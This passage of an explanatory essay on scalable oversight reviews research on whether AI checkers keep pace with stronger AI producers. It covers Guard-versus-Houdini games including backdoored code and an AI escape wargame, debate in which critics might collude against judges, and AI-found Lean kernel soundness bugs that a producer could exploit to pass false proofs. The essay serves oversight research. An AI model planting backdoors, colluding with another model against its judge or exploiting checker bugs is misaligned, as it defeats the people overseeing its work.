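5. **What each check costs.** Almost any product has some flaw that a large enough investigation would find. As a commenter on Wentworth's essay noted, the important question is how large the investigation has to be, and buyers can usually afford only a small one.

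## Experiments that match producers and checkers of different strength

Much of this disagreement is about what happens as models get stronger. In early 2025, Engels and colleagues tried to measure this with four oversight games. They called the checker the Guard and the producer Houdini, and paired every Guard with every Houdini to see what each side gained from extra ability.

### Rating both sides

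Each model played both roles, so it has two Elo ratings in each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. The rating system predicts the result of a match from the difference between the two players' ratings. If the checker's rating is *C* and the producer's is *P*, the checker wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*P* − *C*)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning. A 200-point lead gives the leader about a 76% chance, and a 400-point lead gives about 91%, or odds of ten to one. Engels and colleagues chose the ratings that best fitted the win rates they observed across all the pairs.

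The measure of general ability was each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the chatbot answer they prefer. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, rated 1103, to ChatGPT-4o, rated 1377.

One proposal is that a model's skill at a game depends on its general ability in three phases. Below some level of general ability, the model can't really play, so a small gain doesn't help, just as a toddler who can't make legal chess moves loses every time. Above that level, skill rises linearly with general ability until the model plays as well as anyone can, and then it levels off.

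All three phases appeared in a simple test game. Two players take turns counting, saying one to four numbers per turn, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying "1" and then stopping at 6, 11, 16 and 21. The models wrote programs to play the game. The weakest models often failed to make legal moves, better ones won more, and the strongest found the winning strategy and could not improve further.

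The slope of the middle phase is the number of game points a model gains for each point of general ability. Suppose the slope is 0.3 for a checker and 0.8 for a producer, and the two are evenly matched today. After both gain 400 points of general ability, the checker has gained 120 game points and the producer 320. The producer is now 200 game points ahead, and the checker's win rate has fallen from 50% to 24%. If only the producer had improved, it would be 320 game points ahead and the checker would win about 14% of the time.

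A plateau in the producer's skill at the game can reverse the result. If the producer in this example mastered the game after 100 general points, it would gain only 80 game points. The checker would end up 40 points ahead and win about 56% of the time.

### Four games

In the party game Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify one secret killer. The killer eliminates a villager each night, and each day the surviving players talk and then vote to eliminate a suspect. Both sides played better as their general ability rose, but the villagers improved faster.

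In Debate, the judge is the Guard and the two debaters are the Houdinis. The debate lasts three rounds, and the judge can't see the source text. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the judges' ratings rose while the debaters' stayed flat. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, although the results from one were noisy. On a fourth set, neither side's rating changed much.

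The flat line is encouraging, but one of the two debaters argues for the right answer. If stronger debaters argue better for both the right answer and the wrong one, the two effects could cancel out. The result therefore doesn't show that a judge would stay accurate against a strong deceiver who faced no opponent.

In the Backdoor Code game, Houdini hides a malfunction, or backdoor, in one of 225 working programs. The Guards started with such a large advantage that even the strongest Houdinis won only about half their games against the weakest Guards. But the Guards' ratings hardly rose with general ability, while the Houdinis' rose steeply.

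In Wargames, a fictional company's AI, Houdini, tries to escape and a second AI, the Guard, tries to stop it. Each sends five actions per month to a narrator, which decides what happens and, after five months, whether Houdini has escaped. Stronger Guards did better, but stronger Houdinis did barely better, perhaps because all the models produced the same kinds of plan. The narrator was always Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the ratings depend on one language model's judgments of what is plausible in a story. Engels and colleagues warn that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping.

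The table lists these trends and the calculated chance that a chain of overseers can control a model whose general score is 400 points higher than the first overseer's.

| Game | Checker's rating as ability rises | Producer's rating as ability rises | Success of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Roughly flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
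| Wargames | Rises | Nearly flat | 9.4% |

### Chains of overseers

In the chain, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that works, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. The percentages are the chance that every step succeeds, which Engels and colleagues calculated without running such chains. They used their fitted lines to work out each Guard's chance of winning, multiplied the chances together, and picked the number of equal steps that gave the highest result.

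Suppose both slopes are 1, and a Guard has a 400-point lead over a Houdini of the same general ability. Against a Houdini whose general ability is 400 points higher, the Guard has no lead and wins 50% of the time. If a model halfway between them is added as a step, each Guard has a 200-point lead and wins 76% of the time, so both steps succeed about 58% of the time. With three steps, the success rate drops to 56% because the additional chance to fail outweighs the benefit of making each step easier. If the Guard had no lead at equal general ability, one step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps only 6%.

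Wargames has the lowest figure in the table even though its slopes favor the checker. The AI player escaped often, so the Guards started with little or no advantage, and favorable slopes can't make up for that quickly. In Backdoor Code, the Guards start with an advantage but lose it as the producer improves.

All of these figures fall far short of what people demand of other dangerous technology. Engels and colleagues note that US rules require civilian aircraft to have a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, while the best of the four chains fails almost half the time. In a summary of the work, they add that the calculated success rate falls to nearly zero in all four games once the gap reaches about 1,000 points.

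The exact percentages deserve little weight. The models in the experiment spanned only 274 rating points, so the results for a gap of 400 come from extending the lines beyond the data. The calculation may be too pessimistic, because unequal steps might work better than equal ones. It may also be too optimistic, because it treats a model as trustworthy once its Guard has won and multiplies the steps' chances together, even though the same weakness could defeat several Guards in a row.

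The horizontal axis is also uncertain because Chatbot Arena votes measure how much people like a model's answers, which is not the same as ability. Engels and colleagues suspect that this explains some outliers in the counting game. If the ratings overstate some models' ability, they distort the slopes in all four games. The games are also simple, and the models are from 2024 and early 2025.

### Working backdoors and well-hidden ones

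Stronger Houdinis did better at Backdoor Code because they wrote more backdoors that worked, even though they hid them no better. Suppose, for example, that half of all working backdoors get past a Guard, whoever wrote them. A weak Houdini that produces a working backdoor 20% of the time would win 10% of its games, while a stronger one that succeeds 80% of the time would win 40%. The stronger Houdini's odds of winning would be six times as high, which is worth about 310 Elo points.

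This makes the steep slope less worrying than it looks, because this kind of growth has a limit. Once a Houdini's backdoors always work, it can improve only by hiding them better, and in the example its win rate would stop at 50%. But the checker's early lead is also partly due to the producers' incompetence. A Houdini that failed to write a working backdoor in five attempts lost the game before any Guard checked the code.

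The programs' original tests, which a working backdoor had to pass, also helped the checker. The tests were thorough, and the Houdinis couldn't see them. Most successful backdoors were single conditions that applied only to certain inputs, and Engels and colleagues say a human reviewer would usually find them obvious. Writing and detecting malicious changes could both be quite different in real programs, which span many files and often have weaker tests.

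### Why stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied accidental mistakes, unlike Backdoor Code, where the flaws were deliberate. The researchers had 15 language models answer questions in mathematics (2,347 problems), general knowledge and reasoning. Each model then judged answers from all 15 without seeing the answer key. The models ranged from Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, so the results, like those from the four games, come from models that are now old.

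For each problem, a checker usually saw four correct and four incorrect answers from each producer. Zhou and colleagues measured how often the checker accepted the correct answers and rejected the incorrect ones. They defined a problem's difficulty as the average success rate of all models that tried it.

On harder problems, checkers raised more false alarms, rejecting correct answers, but their recall showed no consistent trend. The checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, so a checker that got its own answer wrong would reject a correct one. On hard problems, 39.1% of false alarms involved such a mistake.

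The producer's strength mainly affected the share of wrong answers that the checker rejected. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics, it rejected 68% of wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. To make the comparison fairer, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every producer had given at least one wrong answer. The pattern held for nearly all checkers, in all three subjects, and for models trained to reason at length.

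Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors. Strong models might miss a case early on and then reason correctly from there, producing a neat solution with a wrong answer. This may explain why accidental errors became harder to spot as producers grew more capable, while planted backdoors did not. An error that a strong model fails to catch in its own reasoning has to look right to that model, whereas both strong and weak Houdinis planted simple conditions in the code.

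Fewer errors can get through in total even when recall is lower, because stronger producers make fewer errors. Suppose the weak model gets 50 of 100 problems wrong and the strong one gets 10 wrong. With the recall figures above, 16 of the weak model's errors would survive the check and about 8 of the strong model's would. The strong model's work is still safer, but almost entirely because it contained fewer errors to begin with; the checker caught fewer than two of them. We couldn't count on that lower total if a strong producer planted errors on purpose, because it could plant any number of them.

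Being better at solving problems helped checkers judge answers, but how much it helped depended on the difficulty of the problems. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the checker's ability. On hard math problems it leveled off at around 65%, and on hard language-reasoning problems the checkers did worse than guessing. On easy problems the gains were largest for the very best checkers.

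Zhou and colleagues also tested whether checking could make up for a weaker producer. On one group of fairly easy math problems, Gemma 2 9B trailed Gemma 2 27B by 10.3 percentage points. When GPT-4o filtered out the answers it judged wrong, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. Checking helped most when the producer was weak or of medium strength. With strong producers, GPT-4o was not much more useful than a small Qwen model, because neither caught many of their errors.

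### When a model checks itself

Earlier work on how the generation-verification gap changes with scale mostly studied models checking their own answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled many answers from a model, kept those the model rated highly, and measured the gap as the resulting improvement in accuracy. If 60% of the original answers and 70% of the kept answers are correct, the gap is 10 percentage points.

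A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point from checking its own work, so the relative gap divides the improvement by the distance to a perfect score. If a model starts 40 points short of a perfect score and gains 10, its relative gap is 25%. With suitable checking methods, the relative gap on math problems grew steadily with the amount of computation used to train the model. The absolute gap, which is the improvement in points, showed no such trend. The smallest models gained nothing from checking their own work, and the gap on trivia questions was close to zero for models of every size.

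Song and colleagues' sudoku results show the risk of relying too much on complexity theory, because a check that is trivial for a short computer program can still be too hard for a language model. On small 4-by-4 puzzles, only the largest models benefited from checking their own answers. Qwen2 72B solved about 9% of the puzzles unaided and had about 26% correct after filtering, while smaller models from the same family gained essentially nothing.

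*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar threshold in models that try to learn from their own feedback. Small models often changed correct solutions to incorrect ones. One medium-sized model could improve itself on logic puzzles about two or three people but not on those about six to eight. Other researchers have reported self-improvement in models of about the same size or smaller, so there is probably no single size at which self-checking starts to work.

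Song and colleagues also varied the strength of the producer and the checker separately. Stronger checkers brought larger gains when the producer stayed the same. The gains shrank as the producer got stronger and the checker stayed the same, which agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found about recall. Having a weak model check a strong one did not always improve the results.

The rising trend for self-checking may not extend to newer models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared models from several families on nine sets of problems. Older models gained from checking their own answers, but models trained to reason at length, such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained very little. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check their work while producing it. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's,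 compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If they are right, the small gain doesn't mean that checking has become useless, because some of it now happens while the model produces its answer.

Stronger models helped more when they checked work from a different family. When they checked their own work or that of closely related models, they often became more likely to accept wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports the same bias in six models that answered questions about medical images. Each was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even though it wasn't told which model had written it. The odds of acceptance were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high, after allowing for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each producer's errors were. At these ratios, a model that accepted half of other models' errors would accept about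 70% to 90% of its own.

A producer and checker of equal strength may be two copies of one model, which share the same blind spots, or two models with the same general rating, whose blind spots may differ. Shared blind spots are a concern for systems like OpenAI's code reviewer, which runs on the same underlying model as the system that writes the code, so a different model of equal ability may be the better checker.

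### Larger models and deceptive web pages

An experiment with deceptive web pages casts doubt on the three-phase line's assumption that more ability never makes a player worse. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested AI agents on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into doing something they don't want. For instance, a shop may preselect expensive shipping and charge everyone who doesn't notice. The agent has to buy what its user asked for and avoid the trap, so the web page is the artifact and the agent is the checker.

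Of the 700 tasks, 100 came from real websites and 600 from sites built for the test. Every trap was avoidable. Without the traps, the leading agents completed nearly all the tasks on the purpose-built sites.

Cuvin and colleagues ran four sizes of one model, Qwen2.5-VL, on the purpose-built sites. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, fell for the trap in 38.5% of attempts, and the largest, with 72 billion, did so in 73.7%. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash more room to reason also raised its rate, from 37.6% to 71.2%. In one task, with little room to reason, Gemini closed a pop-up advertisement for an air fryer and dismissed it as marketing. With much more room, it also closed the pop-up, but later took the advertisement as a hint that the product was good and bought it.

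Part of the increase probably comes from larger models being more competent, as in Backdoor Code. An agent that gets lost before the checkout can't buy the unwanted shipping. The smallest Qwen model reached its user's goal in 11.7% of attempts, and the largest in 38.6%. In at least 49.8% of its attempts, the smallest model neither reached the goal nor fell for the trap. Larger models had more opportunities to be fooled, so the raw rates don't measure how much more likely they were to fall for the same trap once they reached it.

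Other comparisons in the experiment don't show that stronger models are generally easier to mislead. More reasoning made no difference to how often OpenAI's o3 fell for the traps. GPT-5 fell for 70.8% of them and the older GPT-4o for 78.5%. Human volunteers, who also didn't know about the traps, fell for 31% and still completed 81% of the tasks. It is evidently possible to avoid the traps without giving up on the task, but general improvements in the models had not enabled them to do so.

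Telling the agents about dark patterns reduced the patterns' success rate by an average of 12%, while having a second model point out the suspicious element reduced it by 28.6%. The agents sometimes identified a trick and fell for it anyway. One identified a confusing double negative about sharing personal data and then chose the wrong answer.

### Debate with newer models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) revisited debate with models from 2025 and 2026. A strong model answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its answer. A second copy of that model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In a comparison condition, the judge was given the strong model's defense of its answer without a critic.

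Unlike in the Debate game, the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic could help only by improving the check, not by revealing hidden evidence. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges from 0 to 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to how well they identify correct and incorrect answers.

The critic helped in three of five pairings. On the puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 15.7 points when judging Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash gained 14 points when judging Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models in these pairings differed greatly in ability. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles alone and Flash solved 12.5%. A pairing of two Qwen3.5 models on programming problems gained between 7.3 and 14 points, depending on the instructions. In the three successful pairings, the judges improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong answers.

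Two other pairings on programming problems showed no clear benefit. In both, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had little to add. The judges also tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in any pairing, which suggests that a single critique is enough.

Five pairings are too few to fit slopes as Engels and colleagues did, but the successful ones included the most capable models. A weak judge can apparently still benefit from a much stronger critic when it has something concrete to check, such as an input that makes a program fail. But the strong models argued for answers they had chosen themselves, and nobody had told them to deceive the judge. Engels and colleagues warned that advanced debaters might cooperate against the judge instead of exposing each other.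 A critic that is a copy of the producer would be well placed to cooperate with it.

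## Formal proofs checked by a small program

In formal mathematics, the checker can be a small program that applies fixed rules. Persuasion has no effect on it, whereas a critic that is a copy of the producer might be biased toward the producer. Formal proofs are also a good test of the first point in dispute, whether a full specification exists. The specification is the statement of the theorem, written in a language that a computer can process.

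### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. In the proof assistant Lean, a statement is a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof is an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q.

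To prove "if A and B, then B and A" in Lean, a user writes a function that takes a proof of A paired with a proof of B and swaps the two. Lean checks that the swapped pair has a proof of B first and a proof of A second, so it proves "B and A". A programming language does the same kind of check when it rejects code that adds a number to a name. The proof of a deep theorem consists of a huge number of steps about as simple as this one.

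People and AI systems rarely write out all those steps. They write commands such as "simplify this expression", and other parts of Lean work out the details. A small component called the kernel then checks the result. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the parts outside the kernel are untrusted by design. If one of them produces nonsense, the kernel should reject it, whether it came from a student's mistake or from sabotage.

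### Why checking stays cheap

The recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much the effort of finding a proof can differ from the effort of checking it. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean code. Finding it took months of expert-guided work with the model, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

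Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that nanoda, a kernel written independently of Lean's own, accepted the compiled proof after about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. A newer kernel, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64 threads. On a single thread, nanoda would take at most about 37 hours and con-leche at most about three and a half.

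A kernel checks a proof by its contents, regardless of who wrote it. A more capable producer can prove more theorems, but if Lean's logic is consistent, no producer can write a valid proof of a contradiction. So the kernel doesn't have to improve as producers become more capable.

Length is a bigger problem. Con-leche can check all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. However, De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, mentions one project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and warns that the current way of running independent kernels does not scale to that size.

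Producers can also make their proofs shorter. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted the shorter version in a five-hour run.

A kernel sometimes fails to accept a valid proof. Sutherland found that the version of con-leche bundled with Lean did not accept the original Riemann proof because it didn't support one of the proof's data types, though a more recent version did. Another kernel, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. These failures caused short delays but did not lead to any false proof being accepted.

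### Whether the code states the right theorem

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, which may not be the statement people care about. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially one written by AI. The first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one.

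Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean code that seems to express it: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

Lean compiles this statement without an error. Somebody who tried to prove it would discover the mistake, because a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would qualify, and the kernel would accept a very short proof of the statement.

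Sometimes the code is about a different result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, many of them with Lean code. It later withdrew three over a sign error, none of which had Lean code. Buzzard writes that 290 of the theorems came with code, but that in about 38 cases, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader told only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

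A Lean expert can usually spot such a mismatch by reading the statement, but this gets much harder when the statement depends on definitions that nobody has vetted. The Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, took more than 10,000 lines of Lean code on top of Mathlib just to state.

The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines hold the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, which fit none of the general families. Buzzard had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

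Buzzard considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly. If a definition had left one of the groups off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof should have failed. But this reasoning applies only to errors that make the statement false. If a definition were too broad and let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, and a successful proof wouldn't reveal the error.

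Stronger producers could make definitions harder to check, because they can prove theorems about objects that few people know how to define. Shared libraries such as Mathlib reduce the work, because once experts have vetted a definition, every later theorem can use it.

A correct Lean proof can also come with an incorrect written one. An AI system that translates a written argument into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it, leaving any error in the original uncorrected. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written proof. This mismatch is a problem for anyone who wants to learn from the written proof, but the theorem still holds if the Lean statement is right and the kernel was correct to accept the proof.

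Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Turing's theorem, this rules out a method that works for every text, but it leaves open how often translation fails on ordinary papers.

### Compiling the code and comparing statements

Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Buzzard to look at it. He put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files, but he ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

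Checking the Riemann proof with con-leche takes expensive equipment but little mathematical skill, and one person can do part of the work for others. Sutherland published the compiled proof as a 7.7-gigabyte download, so other people can check it without compiling the 17 million lines themselves, though they still need about 50 gigabytes of memory.

Lean code that compiles may not prove what it appears to prove. It can rely on an unfinished result elsewhere in the project, add an assumption, or change how Lean interprets the notation in the theorem. Lean's editor marks a proved theorem with two blue ticks, but the ticks appear even if the theorem depends on an unfinished result.

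The Lean Language Reference's official guide, *Validating a Lean Proof*, recommends different checks for honest and malicious proofs, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. It recommends checking this group with a tool called comparator. The user first writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, exports it as plain data, and has a kernel check it outside the sandbox, where malicious code can't interfere. It then confirms that the proved statement matches the one in the trusted file.

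A simpler check is to list a proof's axioms, the statements it assumes without proof. Lean has three standard ones. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a tiny fake proof that earned the blue ticks. The company had found the underlying bug with GPT-5.6. Given a request for a piece of text at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled code returned the whole original. The two answers contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

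The fake proof used a feature that lets Lean trust the output of compiled code, not an error in the kernel. This trust appears as a fourth assumption in the list of axioms. Lean's developers fixed the memory error behind the bug about three hours after the report, and the remaining mismatch within five days.

### Bugs in the kernel

Buzzard's last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. A bug that lets a kernel accept a false statement is called a soundness bug, and one is enough to "prove" anything. For years, people found very few of them in Lean. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that this changed in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs.

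The best-known case involves the Collatz conjecture that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean's kernel accepted. The conjecture remained open because the disproof relied on a kernel bug. For certain data types defined in terms of themselves, the kernel dropped some parts of the definition before checking them.

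On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. Comparator had also failed to catch the bug because it relied on the same kernel.

Nobody was likely to trigger the bug by accident, because the parts of Lean that process ordinary input catch the faulty definition. A user had to write code that sent the definition directly to the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes an even more limited bug, which Patrick Hulin had found a few days earlier with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Malicious code could exploit that bug only by running in the same process as the kernel, so the bug did not affect comparator.

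Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI model specialized in cybersecurity to search the kernel and found several programming mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists the fixes and marks which bugs affected comparator. In September, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reported three more ways to prove a contradiction, all found with OpenAI's internal models. Again, each required a deliberately constructed input.

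### What a second checker adds

An independent kernel should help, because a false proof would have to get past both programs, but nanoda, one such kernel, had also accepted the Collatz disproof. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that this undermines the case for second checkers, and said he knew of no instance where one had caught a soundness error that the main kernel missed.

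According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the two kernels did not share the bug, and the disproof also exploited an unrelated one in nanoda. De Moura explains that nanoda's developers had fixed that second bug a week before anyone reported the first, but the version that accepted the disproof was a week old. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it.

Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. If it had, the case would illustrate how public bug reports help attackers until everyone has updated.

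The bugs found after July are a better test of whether a second checker helps:

| Bug in Lean | How nanoda did |
|---|---|
| Unchecked parts of a definition (July) | Did not share the bug; an old version accepted the false proof because of a different bug |
| Further mistakes found by Selsam (August) | Caught all of them |
| Stored results that depended on the order of earlier queries (September) | Caught both false proofs |
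| A term that the kernel should have rejected (September) | Accepted the false proof |
| An overflowing counter in Lean's supporting software (September) | Unaffected, because nanoda doesn't use that software |

By September, nanoda had caught several errors of the kind Paulson had never seen a second checker catch, although these came from deliberate tests, not from attempts to pass off false proofs as real. It had also missed one. A second kernel makes an attacker's job harder, but it may share some of the first kernel's bugs, particularly if its developers follow the same design. Lean4lean, for example, had the July bug because it had copied that part of the official kernel.

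Paulson favors a smaller kernel as the remedy. Lean builds self-referential data types into its kernel, while Isabelle, the proof assistant that Paulson created, constructs them from simpler principles outside the kernel, where a mistake can't introduce a contradiction. The July bug supports his argument, since it was in the part of Lean's kernel that handles these types. De Moura reports work on simpler kernels for Lean. However, Paulson notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

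### Attack and repair

One could conclude that AI has made formal checkers less trustworthy, because within about two months, people using AI models found soundness bugs in the official kernel and a false proof that a second kernel accepted. A producer able to find such bugs might exploit one instead of doing the harder work of proving the theorem. Breitner, who helps develop Lean, has not yet seen an AI agent try this without being asked. That is only mildly reassuring, because the most worrying attempts are those that nobody noticed.

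The same abilities have also made the checkers stronger. Claude, for example, wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision and proved it consistent, which means everything it accepts has an interpretation in set theory. If set theory is free of contradictions, con-leche's method can't accept a proof of a contradiction. Con-leche also executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking Mathlib.

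That guarantee is limited because the official kernel checked the consistency proof, so a bug in the kernel could in principle have let a mistake through. Lean's compiler, which turns con-leche into a running program, could also contain errors. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and then proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking method. Rust's compiler is very unlikely to have exactly the same error as Lean's.

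AI seems to help the kernel's defenders more than its attackers. The kernel is one small program that checks every proof, so each fix protects all later proofs. Rechecking old proofs with the repaired kernel would also expose any that relied on the bug. An attacker who finds a bug first has an advantage until someone repairs it. In pure mathematics, the result may be a few days of embarrassment, but the harm could be much worse if people had relied on the false proof to run dangerous software.

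When the weak point is the statement being proved, it is less clear whether the producer or the checker benefits as both grow more capable. A kernel cannot check whether 5,600 lines of definitions describe the objects mathematicians have in mind, and proving the kernel consistent doesn't help.

The Riemann proof passed all four of Buzzard's tests within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two tools matched its theorem to the statement in Mathlib, and several kernels accepted the proof. But these tests were unusually easy to organize, because experts had vetted the statement long before and one of the most famous problems in mathematics attracted plenty of volunteers with large computers. When Buzzard wrote about OpenAI's October papers, more than a month after their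 release, nobody had systematically run the same tests on many of them, though he had no reason to expect the papers to fail.

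## Proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose

Many of the results in OpenAI's October release have no Lean code, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. The specification for the rest is just as exact, because an argument either proves its theorem or doesn't. But a person or a language model has to check the written proof, and either can misread a step.

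Prose proofs leave out steps that the author expects readers to fill in. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that every step after a false claim can still be valid, so nothing looks wrong on the surface. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an AI-written competition proof. The proof showed that a certain set can't contain both a number and its negative, but later treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. A set containing 1 and −2 meets the first condition but not the second.

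### Grading competition proofs

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, had six language models judge AI-written solutions to Olympiad-level problems without an answer key. Two were leading commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other four were smaller models that anyone can download. The solutions came from three collections that human experts had already graded. In two of the collections, a solution counted as correct only if it had earned full marks.

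Average balanced accuracy, which gives sound and flawed proofs equal weight, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By that measure, even the best grader got about one verdict in eight wrong. Naik and colleagues also measured consistency by asking each model about the same proof three times and counting how often all three verdicts agreed. The smaller models were up to about 25% less consistent than the leading ones, a wider gap than in accuracy.

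Prompting GPT-5.2 to check proofs strictly step by step reduced its balanced accuracy by 27.3%, because the model rejected many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suspect that a model checking line by line can miss how a proof's overall structure resolves an apparent problem.

The smaller models fell behind mainly by accepting flawed proofs. On average, they did this 13.3 percentage points more often than the leading models, while the two groups' false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points.

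### Two ways to miss a flaw

Naik and colleagues found two typical failures. In the first, the grader repeats a flawed step and approves it without testing it, as happened with a proof that combined inequalities in an invalid way. In the second, the grader repairs the proof without saying so. When one proof left out part of a case analysis, the grader supplied the missing argument and accepted the proof as complete.

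Repairing a proof takes some mathematical skill, so a more capable grader isn't automatically safe from the second failure. One of the study's prompts makes use of this habit by telling the model to try to repair the proof, and to reject it if it needed any real changes.

That prompt was one of 12 that an AI coding agent wrote to expose errors in different ways. Others told the model, for example, to look for conclusions that don't follow or to search for counterexamples to each lemma. With GPT-OSS-120B, one of the smaller models, the 12 prompts together exposed all but three or five of 140 known errors (the paper gives both figures), while the strictest single prompt exposed only 108.

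However, an error counted as exposed if any one of the 12 prompts revealed it, and some of these prompts rejected more than a third of correct proofs. To reduce false alarms, Naik and colleagues built a panel of 12 checks: a general prompt run five times and seven specialized prompts run once each. The panel accepts a proof if at least eight checks approve it. If all five general checks miss a flaw, the panel rejects the proof only if at least five of the seven specialized checks reject it.

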